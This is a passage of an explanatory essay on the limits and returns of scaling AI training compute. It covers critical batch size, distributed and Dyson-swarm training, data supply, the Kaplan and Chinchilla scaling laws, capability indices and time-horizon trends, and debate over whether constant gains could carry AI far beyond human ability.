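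Larger batches could help more, because they reduce the number of steps. Each batch gives an estimate of how the weights should change, and a larger batch makes the estimate less noisy. Once it is precise enough, extra text adds little. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express the tradeoff as follows:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + B / B_crit)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit / B)

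Here B_crit is the critical batch size, at which a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. Even an infinitely large batch would only halve the number of steps.

By training hundreds of small models, Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly as the square root of the number of training tokens and doesn't depend on model size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also cites evidence that the growth comes mostly from training on more tokens. Bergsma and colleagues quote an earlier fit by Hanlin Zhang's group, for the batch size at which a run needs 20% more tokens than the minimum:

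B = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

For a 10^27 FLOP run on 5.8×10^13 tokens, this gives batches of 67 million tokens and about a million steps. The two groups got nearly the same exponent by different methods, which makes the fifth row of the table more credible than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's cautious starting assumption. The fifth row's assumption would also change the absolute limit. If model depth grows with the 0.27 power of model size, as it did in the models DeepMind trained for its Chinchilla paper, the latency formula gives about 6×10^34 FLOP for a three-month run and 2×10^36 for a one-year run, which is 9.3 orders of magnitude above the reference run.

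Those runs would need batches of 4 to 10 billion tokens, far beyond anything tested. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at Nvidia trained models of up to 72 billion parameters with batches of up to 100 million tokens. With batches that large, results got worse with AdamW, the usual method for adjusting a model's weights to reduce its errors, but held up with two newer methods, Muon and SOAP.

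Developers can also vary the batch size during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) finds that the critical size is near zero at the start of training, rises quickly and then levels off. A one-billion-parameter model trained with small batches at first and larger ones later reached slightly better results in 43% fewer steps.

### Training at several sites

The distance between data centers on Earth limits the size of a training run surprisingly little. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* considers sites on an 11,000-kilometer loop of optical fiber. Light takes 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and combining the results of a step takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. At that rate, a 300-day run could complete 240 million steps. With 60 million tokens per batch, that allows a run of about 6×10^31 FLOP.

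The amount of data is a bigger problem than the delay. Sending the updates for a 16-trillion-parameter model through a single modern network switch would take about five seconds per step and limit the run to 3×10^28 FLOP. More fiber and more switches would raise the limit to between 3×10^29 and 2×10^31 by 2030, and Epoch AI expects them to cost little compared with the chips.

Another solution is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their copies. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that this reduced total communication more than 100-fold and gave better results than ordinary data parallelism. A newer version lets the sites work without waiting for each other. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), it performs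 about as well as ordinary training, even when hardware keeps failing. Google DeepMind (2026) says that one such run, over connections of ordinary internet speed, finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization.

These methods make it easier to use chips in many places, but each site still has to carry out its steps in sequence.

### A run spread across a Dyson swarm

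Light takes about 1,000 seconds to cross a swarm two astronomical units wide. In ordinary training, every part of the swarm would need results from every other part before starting the next step, so each step would take at least that long, and a year would allow at most about 31,600 steps.

Present runs take many more steps. Dividing a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, about the largest that Epoch AI knew of in 2024, into batches of 60 million gives 250,000 steps. Zhang's fit gives about a million steps for a run the size of the reference run. A swarm that synchronized at every step would need about 8 years just to take 250,000 steps, and about 32 years to take a million.

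A run that made full use of the swarm would need far more steps. At 10^47 FLOP, twenty orders of magnitude above the reference run, the same fit gives batches of 3.4 trillion tokens and about 2×10^11 steps. To finish in a year, the run would have to complete each step in 0.16 milliseconds, in which light travels less than 50 kilometers. Unlimited batch sizes would reduce the number of steps about sixfold, to 3.4×10^10, which would still take about a million years at 1,000 seconds per step.

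A more compact computer would be faster, but a computer has to be large enough to shed its heat. At Landauer's limit for 300 kelvin, performing 10^47 FLOP in a year would produce about 10^20 watts of heat. A sphere radiating that much heat at 300 kelvin would be about 270,000 kilometers across, and light would take 0.9 seconds to cross it. Even if each training step required only one crossing and batches could be arbitrarily large, the run would take about 1,000 years.

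Methods like DiLoCo would narrow this gap but not close it. For a 10^47 FLOP run to finish in a year, each part of the two-unit swarm would need to take about six million steps between exchanges. The measured 100-fold reduction in communication is nearly five orders of magnitude short of that. The fit for batch size comes from small models, so applying it to 10^47 FLOP is an enormous extrapolation. But an exponent of 0.5 instead of 0.47 would reduce the number of steps only about fivefold.

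### How long a run can last

A longer run would allow more steps, but at present a developer gains little from one lasting much more than a year. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget who wants a model by a certain date. Starting later leaves less time to compute, but the developer can buy better chips for the same money. If computing per dollar grows exponentially at rate g, a run of length L that ends at time T delivers:

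total compute ∝ e^(g(T − L)) × L

This is largest when L = 1/g. For a run longer than that, the developer would get more computing done by waiting and buying better hardware.

Better algorithms and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, so their growth rates add to g.

| What improves while the developer waits | Best length of run |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
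| Hardware, algorithms and budget | 6.5 months |
| The same, adding new chips during the run | 10.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues added the last case in May 2026. It is probably the most realistic for a large developer, which can add chips to a run as they arrive but often has to choose its training method at the start.

Using newer growth rates for hardware and algorithms, Epoch AI estimates that the longest sensible run is 8.6 months, with a 90% range of 6 to 14 months. Training times for leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, based on 38 models. At that pace, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Extending the reference run from 100 days to 8.6 months would add only 0.4 orders of magnitude of compute.

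This limit exists only while technology improves quickly. If chips and algorithms were so close to their physical limits that they improved by only 1% a year, the best length for a training run would be about a century, so a civilization with a Dyson swarm might reasonably train a model for that long. That would allow about three million synchronized steps across the swarm, which is still about ten thousand times too few for a run of 10^47 FLOP.

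### How much text a run would need

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also sets the size of the training text. Since compute is 6 × N × D and D is 20N:

training tokens = √(20 × compute / 6)

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, with a range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion if private text is included.

| Run (FLOP) | Training tokens | Multiple of the web's text |
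|---|---|---|
| 10^27 (reference run) | 5.8×10^13 | 0.1 |
| 8×10^28 | 5×10^14 | 1 |
| 4×10^31 (a year of world electricity) | 1.2×10^16 | 23 |
| 2×10^36 (a year of sunlight meeting the Earth) | 2.7×10^18 | 5,400 |
| 10^47 | 5.8×10^23 | 1.2 billion |

A training run with 1.9 orders of magnitude more compute than the reference run would use all the text on the web. To supply enough text for the largest run in the table, ten billion people would each have to write one token a second for 1.8 million years. Many developers use more than the 20 tokens per parameter assumed here, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. They would run out of text at a lower level of compute.

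Images and video would add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as the text. Epoch AI counts roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online, and treats each image or second of video as about 22 tokens. Allowing for growth, filtering and repeated use, it estimates that all this material could support training runs of 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP by 2030.

Developers can also train on the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that repeating text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, but that the benefit fades with further repetition. Four times as many tokens would support 16 times as much compute, or 1.2 more orders of magnitude.

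Any much larger run depends on computer-generated data. Epoch AI argues that this could work because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A model can write many solutions to a programming problem, run tests on them, and keep those that pass. A model can also produce better text by reasoning step by step. Epoch AI estimates that ten times more compute per answer improves quality about as much as ten times more training compute. On that basis, generating a model's training text would take about as much compute as training the model, which would reduce the largest possible run by only 0.3 orders of magnitude.

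In 2024, Epoch AI considered the evidence for training on synthetic data mixed and left such data out of its forecast. Models trained heavily on their own output can get worse, and an imperfect checker eventually stops improving the data. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI partly credits for GPT-6 Astra, has since provided stronger evidence, at least for tasks with checkable answers. According to Transformer, in 2025 training models to reason gave developers gains comparable to those from larger pre-training runs, for a time at a tiny fraction of the cost.

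Reinforcement learning can use a lot of compute with little human text. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit of information about an attempt, even if the attempt took millions of tokens to write. Reinforcement learning also suits computers that are far apart, because they can work on separate attempts and exchange only finished results and new weights. But its gains may not continue at the same pace. Epoch AI's researchers, quoted by Transformer, thought in 2025 that post-training could keep growing for little more than a year before its cost caught up with that of pre-training.

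*But won't we run out of data*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a data shortage would only delay progress. People learn from far less data than language models do, so more efficient methods must be possible, and researchers have a good record of finding them. The human example shows that intelligence doesn't require 10^23 tokens, but not that a more efficient learner could use 10^47 FLOP, since a method that needs much less data may also need much less compute.

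### Many runs, many copies and longer reasoning

Compute that doesn't fit into one run can still be useful. A year of the Sun's output at today's efficiency would power about 5×10^18 separate runs the size of the reference run. Each could run in one part of a swarm without waiting for signals from the others. Developers could try different training methods or train specialized models, then use the best results in the next generation, though the generations would still have to run one after another.

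They could also run more copies of a finished model. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter. A 10^27 FLOP run produces a model with 2.9 trillion parameters under the 20-token rule, so one copy writing 100 tokens a second all year would use about 1.8×10^22 FLOP. World electricity could power roughly two billion copies, and the Sun could power about 3×10^23.

The value of so many copies depends on the work. They could search for a mathematical proof in parallel, because a checker could verify a correct proof from any of them. They could speed up a project much less if each stage depends on the last. If 1% of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can finish it more than 100 times faster than one copy could.

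Each copy can also reason for longer before it answers. Epoch AI estimates that giving a model ten times more compute for reasoning improves its performance about as much as training it with ten times more. DeepMind had already found a related tradeoff with AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. DeepMind used about 100 times more compute to simulate games than to train the network. Longer reasoning also adds delay, because a model writes its tokens one at a time. At 100 tokens a second, it can write about three billion in a year.

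Developers already divide their compute in this way. According to Transformer, a 10^27 FLOP pre-training run in early 2025 would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which Josh You of Epoch AI said "would be pretty irresponsible." AI use is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

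With anything like present methods, at most about nine of the 26.6 orders of magnitude between the reference run and the Sun's output at Landauer's limit could therefore go into training a single model. The other 17 or so could only go toward more models, more copies and longer reasoning. Measurements of how much a model improves with ten times more training compute don't apply to those 17.

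## How much capability does a tenfold increase in compute buy?

Training a language model with ten times more compute removes about a third of its avoidable prediction error. On broader measures, each tenfold increase has come with a gain of about 20 points on an index of AI capabilities and a 27-fold increase in the length of software tasks that models can do. The last two figures overstate the effect of compute because training methods were improving at the same time.

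### Three shapes of return

Suppose a model scores 50 on some measure, and ten times more compute raises the score to 60. Further tenfold increases could raise the score by the same amount each time (a logarithmic return), by the same percentage each time (a power law), or by less and less as it approaches a ceiling.

| Orders of compute added | Same amount: 50 + 10n | Same percentage: 50 × 1.2^n | Levelling off: 70 − 20 × 0.5^n |
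|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 72 | 65 |
| 3 | 80 | 86 | 67.5 |
| 4 | 90 | 104 | 69 |

We can't determine the shape from the first tenfold increase, and after the second, the three scores are still within seven points of each other. Telling the shapes apart requires measurements over several orders of magnitude.

A power law can also describe something that shrinks. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts an error by 30%, an error of 100 falls to 70, 49 and then 34. The percentage stays the same, but each step removes less than the one before.

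### Prediction error

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of e^-2, or about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss followed a power law in compute:

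loss = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 2.7×10^28 FLOP. Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^-0.05 ≈ 0.89, an 11% reduction. The relationship held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The formula implies that enough compute would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance must eventually flatten out.

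Two years later, DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and added a floor. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula, known as the Chinchilla formula after the model they built to test it:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is again the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training text. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss.

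The effect of ten times more compute follows from the formula. Training takes C = 6ND operations, and the split between N and D that gives the lowest loss is:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Putting these into the two penalties makes both shrink at the same rate:

reducible loss ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The DeepMind fit had α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, so the exponent is −0.155. Ten times more compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^-0.155 = 0.70, a fall of 30%. (As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays nearly constant when α and β are about equal. That is the basis of the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.)

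The published numbers were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from the colors of a graph in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula. The original numbers implied a ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. Their error margins were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's lead researchers confirmed that the errors arose because the software searching for the best fit had stopped too early. In the new fit, α is 0.348 and β is 0.366, and reducible loss falls 34% with each tenfold increase in compute.

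The next table applies each formula to the reference run and to a run ten times larger.

| Formula | Loss at 10^27 FLOP | Reducible part | Fall per order in the reducible part | Fall in total loss from 10^27 to 10^28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 1.18 | all of it | 11% | 11% |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 1.76 | 0.07 | 30% | 1.2% |
| Chinchilla, 2024 fit | 1.86 | 0.04 | 34% | 0.8% |

The losses in the first row are not strictly comparable with those in the other two, because the researchers used different texts and divided them into tokens differently. Still, the percentages show how much the floor matters. Ten times more compute removes a third of the reducible loss in the Chinchilla formula, compared with Kaplan's 11%, but it lowers the total loss far less because so little reducible loss remains. Under the 2024 fit, using ten times the reference run's compute would raise the typical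 probability of the right token from 15.6% to 15.8%.

The reducible loss remaining at 10^27 FLOP is very uncertain. The formula puts it at 0.04, but the standard error on the floor in the 2024 fit is 0.03, and the floors in the two Chinchilla fits differ by 0.12. The reference run also uses 3.2 orders of magnitude more compute than Chinchilla, the largest model DeepMind used to test its predictions.

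Recent work confirms that such extrapolation is risky. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula describes DeepMind's own data well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute grows. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula nearly halved the error within the range of the data but was only about 6% better on the runs furthest outside that range. When it was fitted to fewer runs, its advantage at long range was about sixfold. The fall of about a third per order of magnitude is therefore well supported for runs that researchers have measured, but less certain for runs of 10^27 FLOP.

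### Performance on tasks

Few people care directly about how well a model predicts text. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many tests of AI models into one score. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored a record 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169.

The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch AI reports. These models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. With training compute growing 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, the gain is:

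14 / 0.7 = 20 points per order

The index has risen in a straight line while compute grew exponentially, which is the pattern of a logarithmic return.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. Then it has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that the model usually works several times faster than a person.

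Time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They grew from about an hour in March 2025 to a little over a day in November 2026. Doubling every 3.6 months means 3.3 doublings a year, so:

3.3 / 0.7 = 4.8 doublings per order

2^4.8 ≈ 27

Time horizons therefore grow about 27-fold for each tenfold increase in training compute. This is a much steeper power law than any for prediction error.

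Both calculations attribute all of the improvement to growth in compute. A better estimate uses effective compute, which also counts gains from better algorithms. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord cites an older Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. Adding this to the 0.7 orders a year from compute growth gives 1.18 orders a year for effective compute. The last column of the table shows the gain from ten times more compute if the algorithms stay the same.

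| Measure | Growth | Gain per order, crediting compute with everything | Gain per order of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, since reasoning models | 14 points a year | 20 points | 12 points |
| ECI, models without reasoning | 6 points a year | 9 points | 5 points |
| Time horizon, since 2019 | doubles in 197 days | 6-fold | 3-fold |
| Time horizon, since 2023 | doubles in 131 days | 16-fold | 5-fold |
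| Time horizon, November 2026 report | doubles in 3.6 months | 27-fold | 7-fold |

METR (2026) calculated the two longer doubling times in January. The gain from each tenfold increase in compute is more than four times as large in the latest period as in the longest, even though the calculation assumes the same growth in compute throughout. If compute alone were driving time horizons, the gain should be about the same in every period.

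Since GPT-4, however, compute for the largest public runs has grown only about threefold a year, or 0.48 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the crude calculation gives a gain of 29 ECI points and a time horizon more than 120 times longer per order of magnitude. Using effective compute lowers these figures to 15 points and 11 times. Slower growth in compute can't have made each operation more useful, so the larger numbers suggest that other causes account for more of the improvement.

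### Separating the causes

Reasoning is one of those causes. If models without reasoning gain 6 ECI points a year and the leading models gain 14, reasoning accounts for more than half of the progress. The remaining 6 points still include gains from better algorithms. Excluding those leaves about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. This comparison is rough because developers have put much of their effort into reasoning since late 2024, so the slower trend may understate what larger training runs could have achieved without it.

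Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Ord (2025), in *How well does RL scale?*, argues that most of the gains from this training come from letting the finished model think for longer, which takes more compute per answer. With answers of a fixed length, he finds some improvement, but too little to drive AI progress. If he is right, the 20 points and the 27-fold increase reflect returns to both training compute and the compute used to answer, while the calculation includes only training compute.

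Individual models also show how much training methods matter. Transformer reports that xAI had trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model at the time, but observers did not judge it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' newer algorithms. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

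Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found many earlier examples of small models outperforming much larger ones on a public leaderboard. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which had more than 20 times as many parameters. Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with less than 5% of its parameters. Parameters are only a loose guide to compute, because developers often train small models on much more text. Still, these cases show that better data and training methods can make up for a large difference in size.

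AI systems now help develop their successors, which is another cause. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this. If the rate of progress doubles while compute keeps growing at its old rate, the apparent gain from each tenfold increase in compute doubles too.

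It may be impossible to separate compute from algorithms completely. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers whether much algorithmic progress depends on methods that work only at large scale. If it does, researchers would stop finding such methods if training runs stopped growing, and effective compute would understate the contribution of the physical compute that made the methods useful. Reinforcement learning may be an example, since it needs a capable model to start from.

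### How reliable are time horizons?

Task length is also an uneven measure of AI capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

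This probably inflated the growth in time horizons while the leading models were in that range. It can't explain the recent acceleration, because their horizons had already reached about an hour by March 2025.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor would not change the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, but an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used stronger professionals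 for the harder tasks, which would distort the trend.

### Chess, weather and other fields

Other fields have a much longer record of how computing power affects performance. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected data on both for five of these fields and fitted a straight line of performance against the logarithm of computing power in each.

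| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times more computing power | Variation in performance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecast, three days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Offshore oil exploration by BP | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

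In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear improvement.

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and the number of positions it must evaluate multiplies with every move. If each player has ten possible moves, a tenfold increase in computing power lets the program look one move further ahead. Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the length of a block's sides takes eight times as much computation. Ten times more computing power therefore makes each side only about half as long.

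Chess ratings also show that the shape of the returns to compute depends on the scale used to measure them. On the Elo scale, a 400-point advantage means odds of ten to one. The 242-point advantage from ten times more compute therefore gives odds of 10^(242/400), or about four to one, so the stronger program should score about 80% against the weaker. With a hundred times more compute, the odds are 16 to one and the score is 94%. With a thousand times more, they are 65 to one and 98.5%. In the same games, each tenfold increase adds a fixed amount to the rating and multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, while the score levels off. The straight line on the ECI is likewise partly a result of how the index scores models.

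The evidence is strongest for chess and weather. The designers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, estimated when planning their hardware that each tenfold increase in speed would add 200 rating points. Thompson and colleagues found a similar gain of 242 points, but the Deep Blue estimate depends less on changes in software because it concerns a single type of machine. The error in three-day weather forecasts fell by 2.8°F between 1972 and 2017, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. At its average growth rate, computing power increased by about 7.7 orders of magnitude over those years, which should have reduced the error by 2.5°F.

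The protein result depends on only five systems, because few of the roughly 200 papers the researchers examined reported their computing power. One of the five, AlphaFold 2, also had a new design, so some of the improvement along the line came from better methods rather than more computing power.

The oil result is weaker still. The researchers had planned to study four companies but had usable data only for BP, whose computing power grew 200,000-fold from 1999 to 2020. At 43 percentage points per tenfold increase, this growth alone would have added 228 points to BP's success rate, which can't exceed 100%. The researchers offset this gain by assuming that drilling became harder, which lowered the rate by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the same period. A small error in separating two such large and opposite trends would greatly change the result.

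Software improved along with hardware in every field. A modern chess program could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, so the 88% in the table can't mean that algorithms contributed only 12% of the progress. Thompson and colleagues cite experiments within each field to defend their causal reading. American forecasters, for example, test whether a model improves when they run it for twice as long. Such tests show that computing power helps, but a line fitted to decades of records can still exaggerate how much.

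### Are the returns poor?

Ord sees these patterns as evidence that AI scales badly. In his essay for Forethought, he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. By the Kaplan formula, accuracy then grows with the twentieth root of compute, so:

compute ∝ accuracy^20

Doubling the accuracy (halving the loss) takes 2^20, or about a million, times more compute. The Chinchilla results imply that even more is needed, because the loss also levels off. Ord compares scaling to a brute-force search, in which each small step forward takes enormously more resources. Better algorithms don't change his conclusion, since they reduce the compute needed by a constant factor without changing the exponent. He argues that progress has looked fast because developers increased their spending so quickly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that after another halving or two, "probably it's game over."

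The figure of a million assumes that training could remove all of the loss. By the two Chinchilla fits, halving only the reducible part takes about 50 to 90 times more compute. That is close to the 70-fold increase Ord gives for each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each of those generations therefore removed about half of the remaining reducible loss, which is a more natural description of what users noticed. Ord's main point still holds, because each halving takes about 70 times as much compute as the last and removes half as much loss.

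Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, tries to explain why progress has continued despite such returns. In Lu's view, the compute in a scaling law is an abstract quantity of work done by the model, and its cost depends on how efficiently hardware and software carry it out. Efficiency gains can therefore keep progress affordable even if the exponent doesn't improve. At present, these gains cover only a small part of the cost. AI chip performance per dollar grows by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, so it takes about six years before a fixed budget can buy ten times as much compute.

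A small fall in loss can also make a model much more useful, because loss is an average over every token and small differences accumulate in long texts. By the 2024 fit, going from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.014 per token. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the difference adds up to 14, so the model assigns the real passage a probability about a million (e^14) times higher. We therefore can't tell from the loss alone how much more useful a tenfold increase in compute makes a model.

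Long tasks have a similar effect. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, any mistake ruins it, and a model makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps. The model succeeds 37% of the time. If ten times more compute cuts its error rate by 30%, it succeeds 50% of the time. But its time horizon, the length of task it can finish half the time, grows only 1.4-fold. Models' time horizons have grown three- to sevenfold for each tenfold increase in effective compute, so making fewer mistakes per step explains only part of the gain. The rest must have other causes, such as models learning to notice and correct their mistakes.

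Some tasks also have a threshold. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, accepts that returns are shrinking but suggests that a relatively small improvement may be enough to make a valuable or dangerous ability available. It describes a projection in which a billion-dollar version of a model would pass only about 80% of a test and a trillion-dollar version 90%. Record pass rates have already exceeded both, because people found better ways to use existing models. In weather forecasting, a third of a degree is a modest return on ten times more computing power, but American forecasts are worth an estimated $31.5 billion a year, so modest improvements can pay for themselves.

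Ord accepts that usefulness may grow much faster than accuracy. AI that could do more than half of all human work would be worth an enormous investment, even with poor technical returns. If each model earned enough to pay for the next, developers could keep scaling until they ran short of power, chips or data. His main disagreement with supporters of scaling is therefore about its smooth curves, which he sees as evidence that returns are predictable. He thinks the case for spending so much has to come from what the models can do.

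Evidence from real work is less encouraging than the test results. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messy ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from test scores with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, which would mean that a tenfold increase in compute lengthens the real tasks that models can complete by a smaller factor than it lengthens METR's. If the gap were constant, the factor would be the same for both.

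## What would constant gains add up to over twenty orders of magnitude?

If every tenfold increase in compute kept adding 20 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), twenty such increases would add 400 points. The leading model of November 2026 scores 174. If each increase instead added 10% less than the one before, starting from 20 points, no amount of compute could add more than 200 points. Measurements so far cover too few orders of magnitude to show which case holds.

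### The argument

Going from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP takes 9×10^27 extra operations, and going from 10^46 to 10^47 takes 9×10^46. If both steps bring the same improvement, each extra operation in the later step contributes 10^19 times less. Each tenfold step takes ten times as many extra operations as the one before, but twenty equal gains still add up to twenty times the first. Even diminishing returns this extreme therefore put no ceiling on progress, and they don't prove that AI must stall near the human level.

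The argument that AI could go far beyond human ability needs four premises. Twenty more orders of magnitude of compute must be available in a form that improves AI. Each order of magnitude must bring the same gain on some measure. Those gains must still matter when scores are already high. And human ability must be well below the best possible.

Forethought counts how many orders of magnitude remain before physical limits and suggests that AI could become extremely capable if those limits are very distant. It doesn't assume constant gains, and it warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before AI reaches them.

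Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the premise about human ability in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Lawfare, they argue in part that no law of physics keeps silicon minds inferior to biological ones. The book adds that a person runs on about 100 watts. Over 30 years that comes to about 10^11 joules, and the reference run used about 20,000 times as much. General intelligence can therefore develop on far less energy than AI training uses today, but the comparison doesn't show how far a machine could surpass a person.

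Yudkowsky has also argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses his view that a mouse is much further from an average person than an average person is from Einstein. If that is right, a few steps could take AI past every human. The essay also gives reasons for doubt. For instance, the worst human chess players may play about as badly as anyone can, in which case the human range in chess covers much of the scale.

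The argument doesn't require progress to speed up. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* examines the stronger idea that an AI could use its intelligence to make itself smarter, and identifies the returns on that reinvestment as the key issue. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the hypothesis that such self-improvement would accelerate until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Someone could accept his objections and still believe that twenty equal gains, spread over centuries, would take AI far beyond human ability.

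A 2026 LessWrong post, *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, estimates how fast AI would pass through the human range of intelligence, which Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected to happen quickly. It puts the rate at about 50 IQ points for each order of magnitude of effective compute. A computer powered by the whole Sun might have 25 orders of magnitude more compute than today's GPUs, which would add 1,000 to 1,500 IQ points. The post presents this total as modest because other writers had imagined machines with an IQ of 3,000. The same estimate could be used to argue that superhuman AI is likely or that godlike AI is impossible.

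### Adding up the gains

Researchers measure a language model's loss in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Lowering the loss by one nat makes the right token e (about 2.7) times more probable. Under DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, the reducible loss at 10^27 FLOP is about 0.07 nats per token, and it falls with the 0.155 power of compute. After twenty more orders:

0.07 / 10^(0.155 × 20) = 0.07 / 1,260 ≈ 0.00006 nats per token

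The first five orders of magnitude of compute remove 83% of the reducible loss and the next five remove another 14%, leaving 3% for the last ten. Over all twenty, the typical probability of the right token rises from 17.2% to 18.5%.

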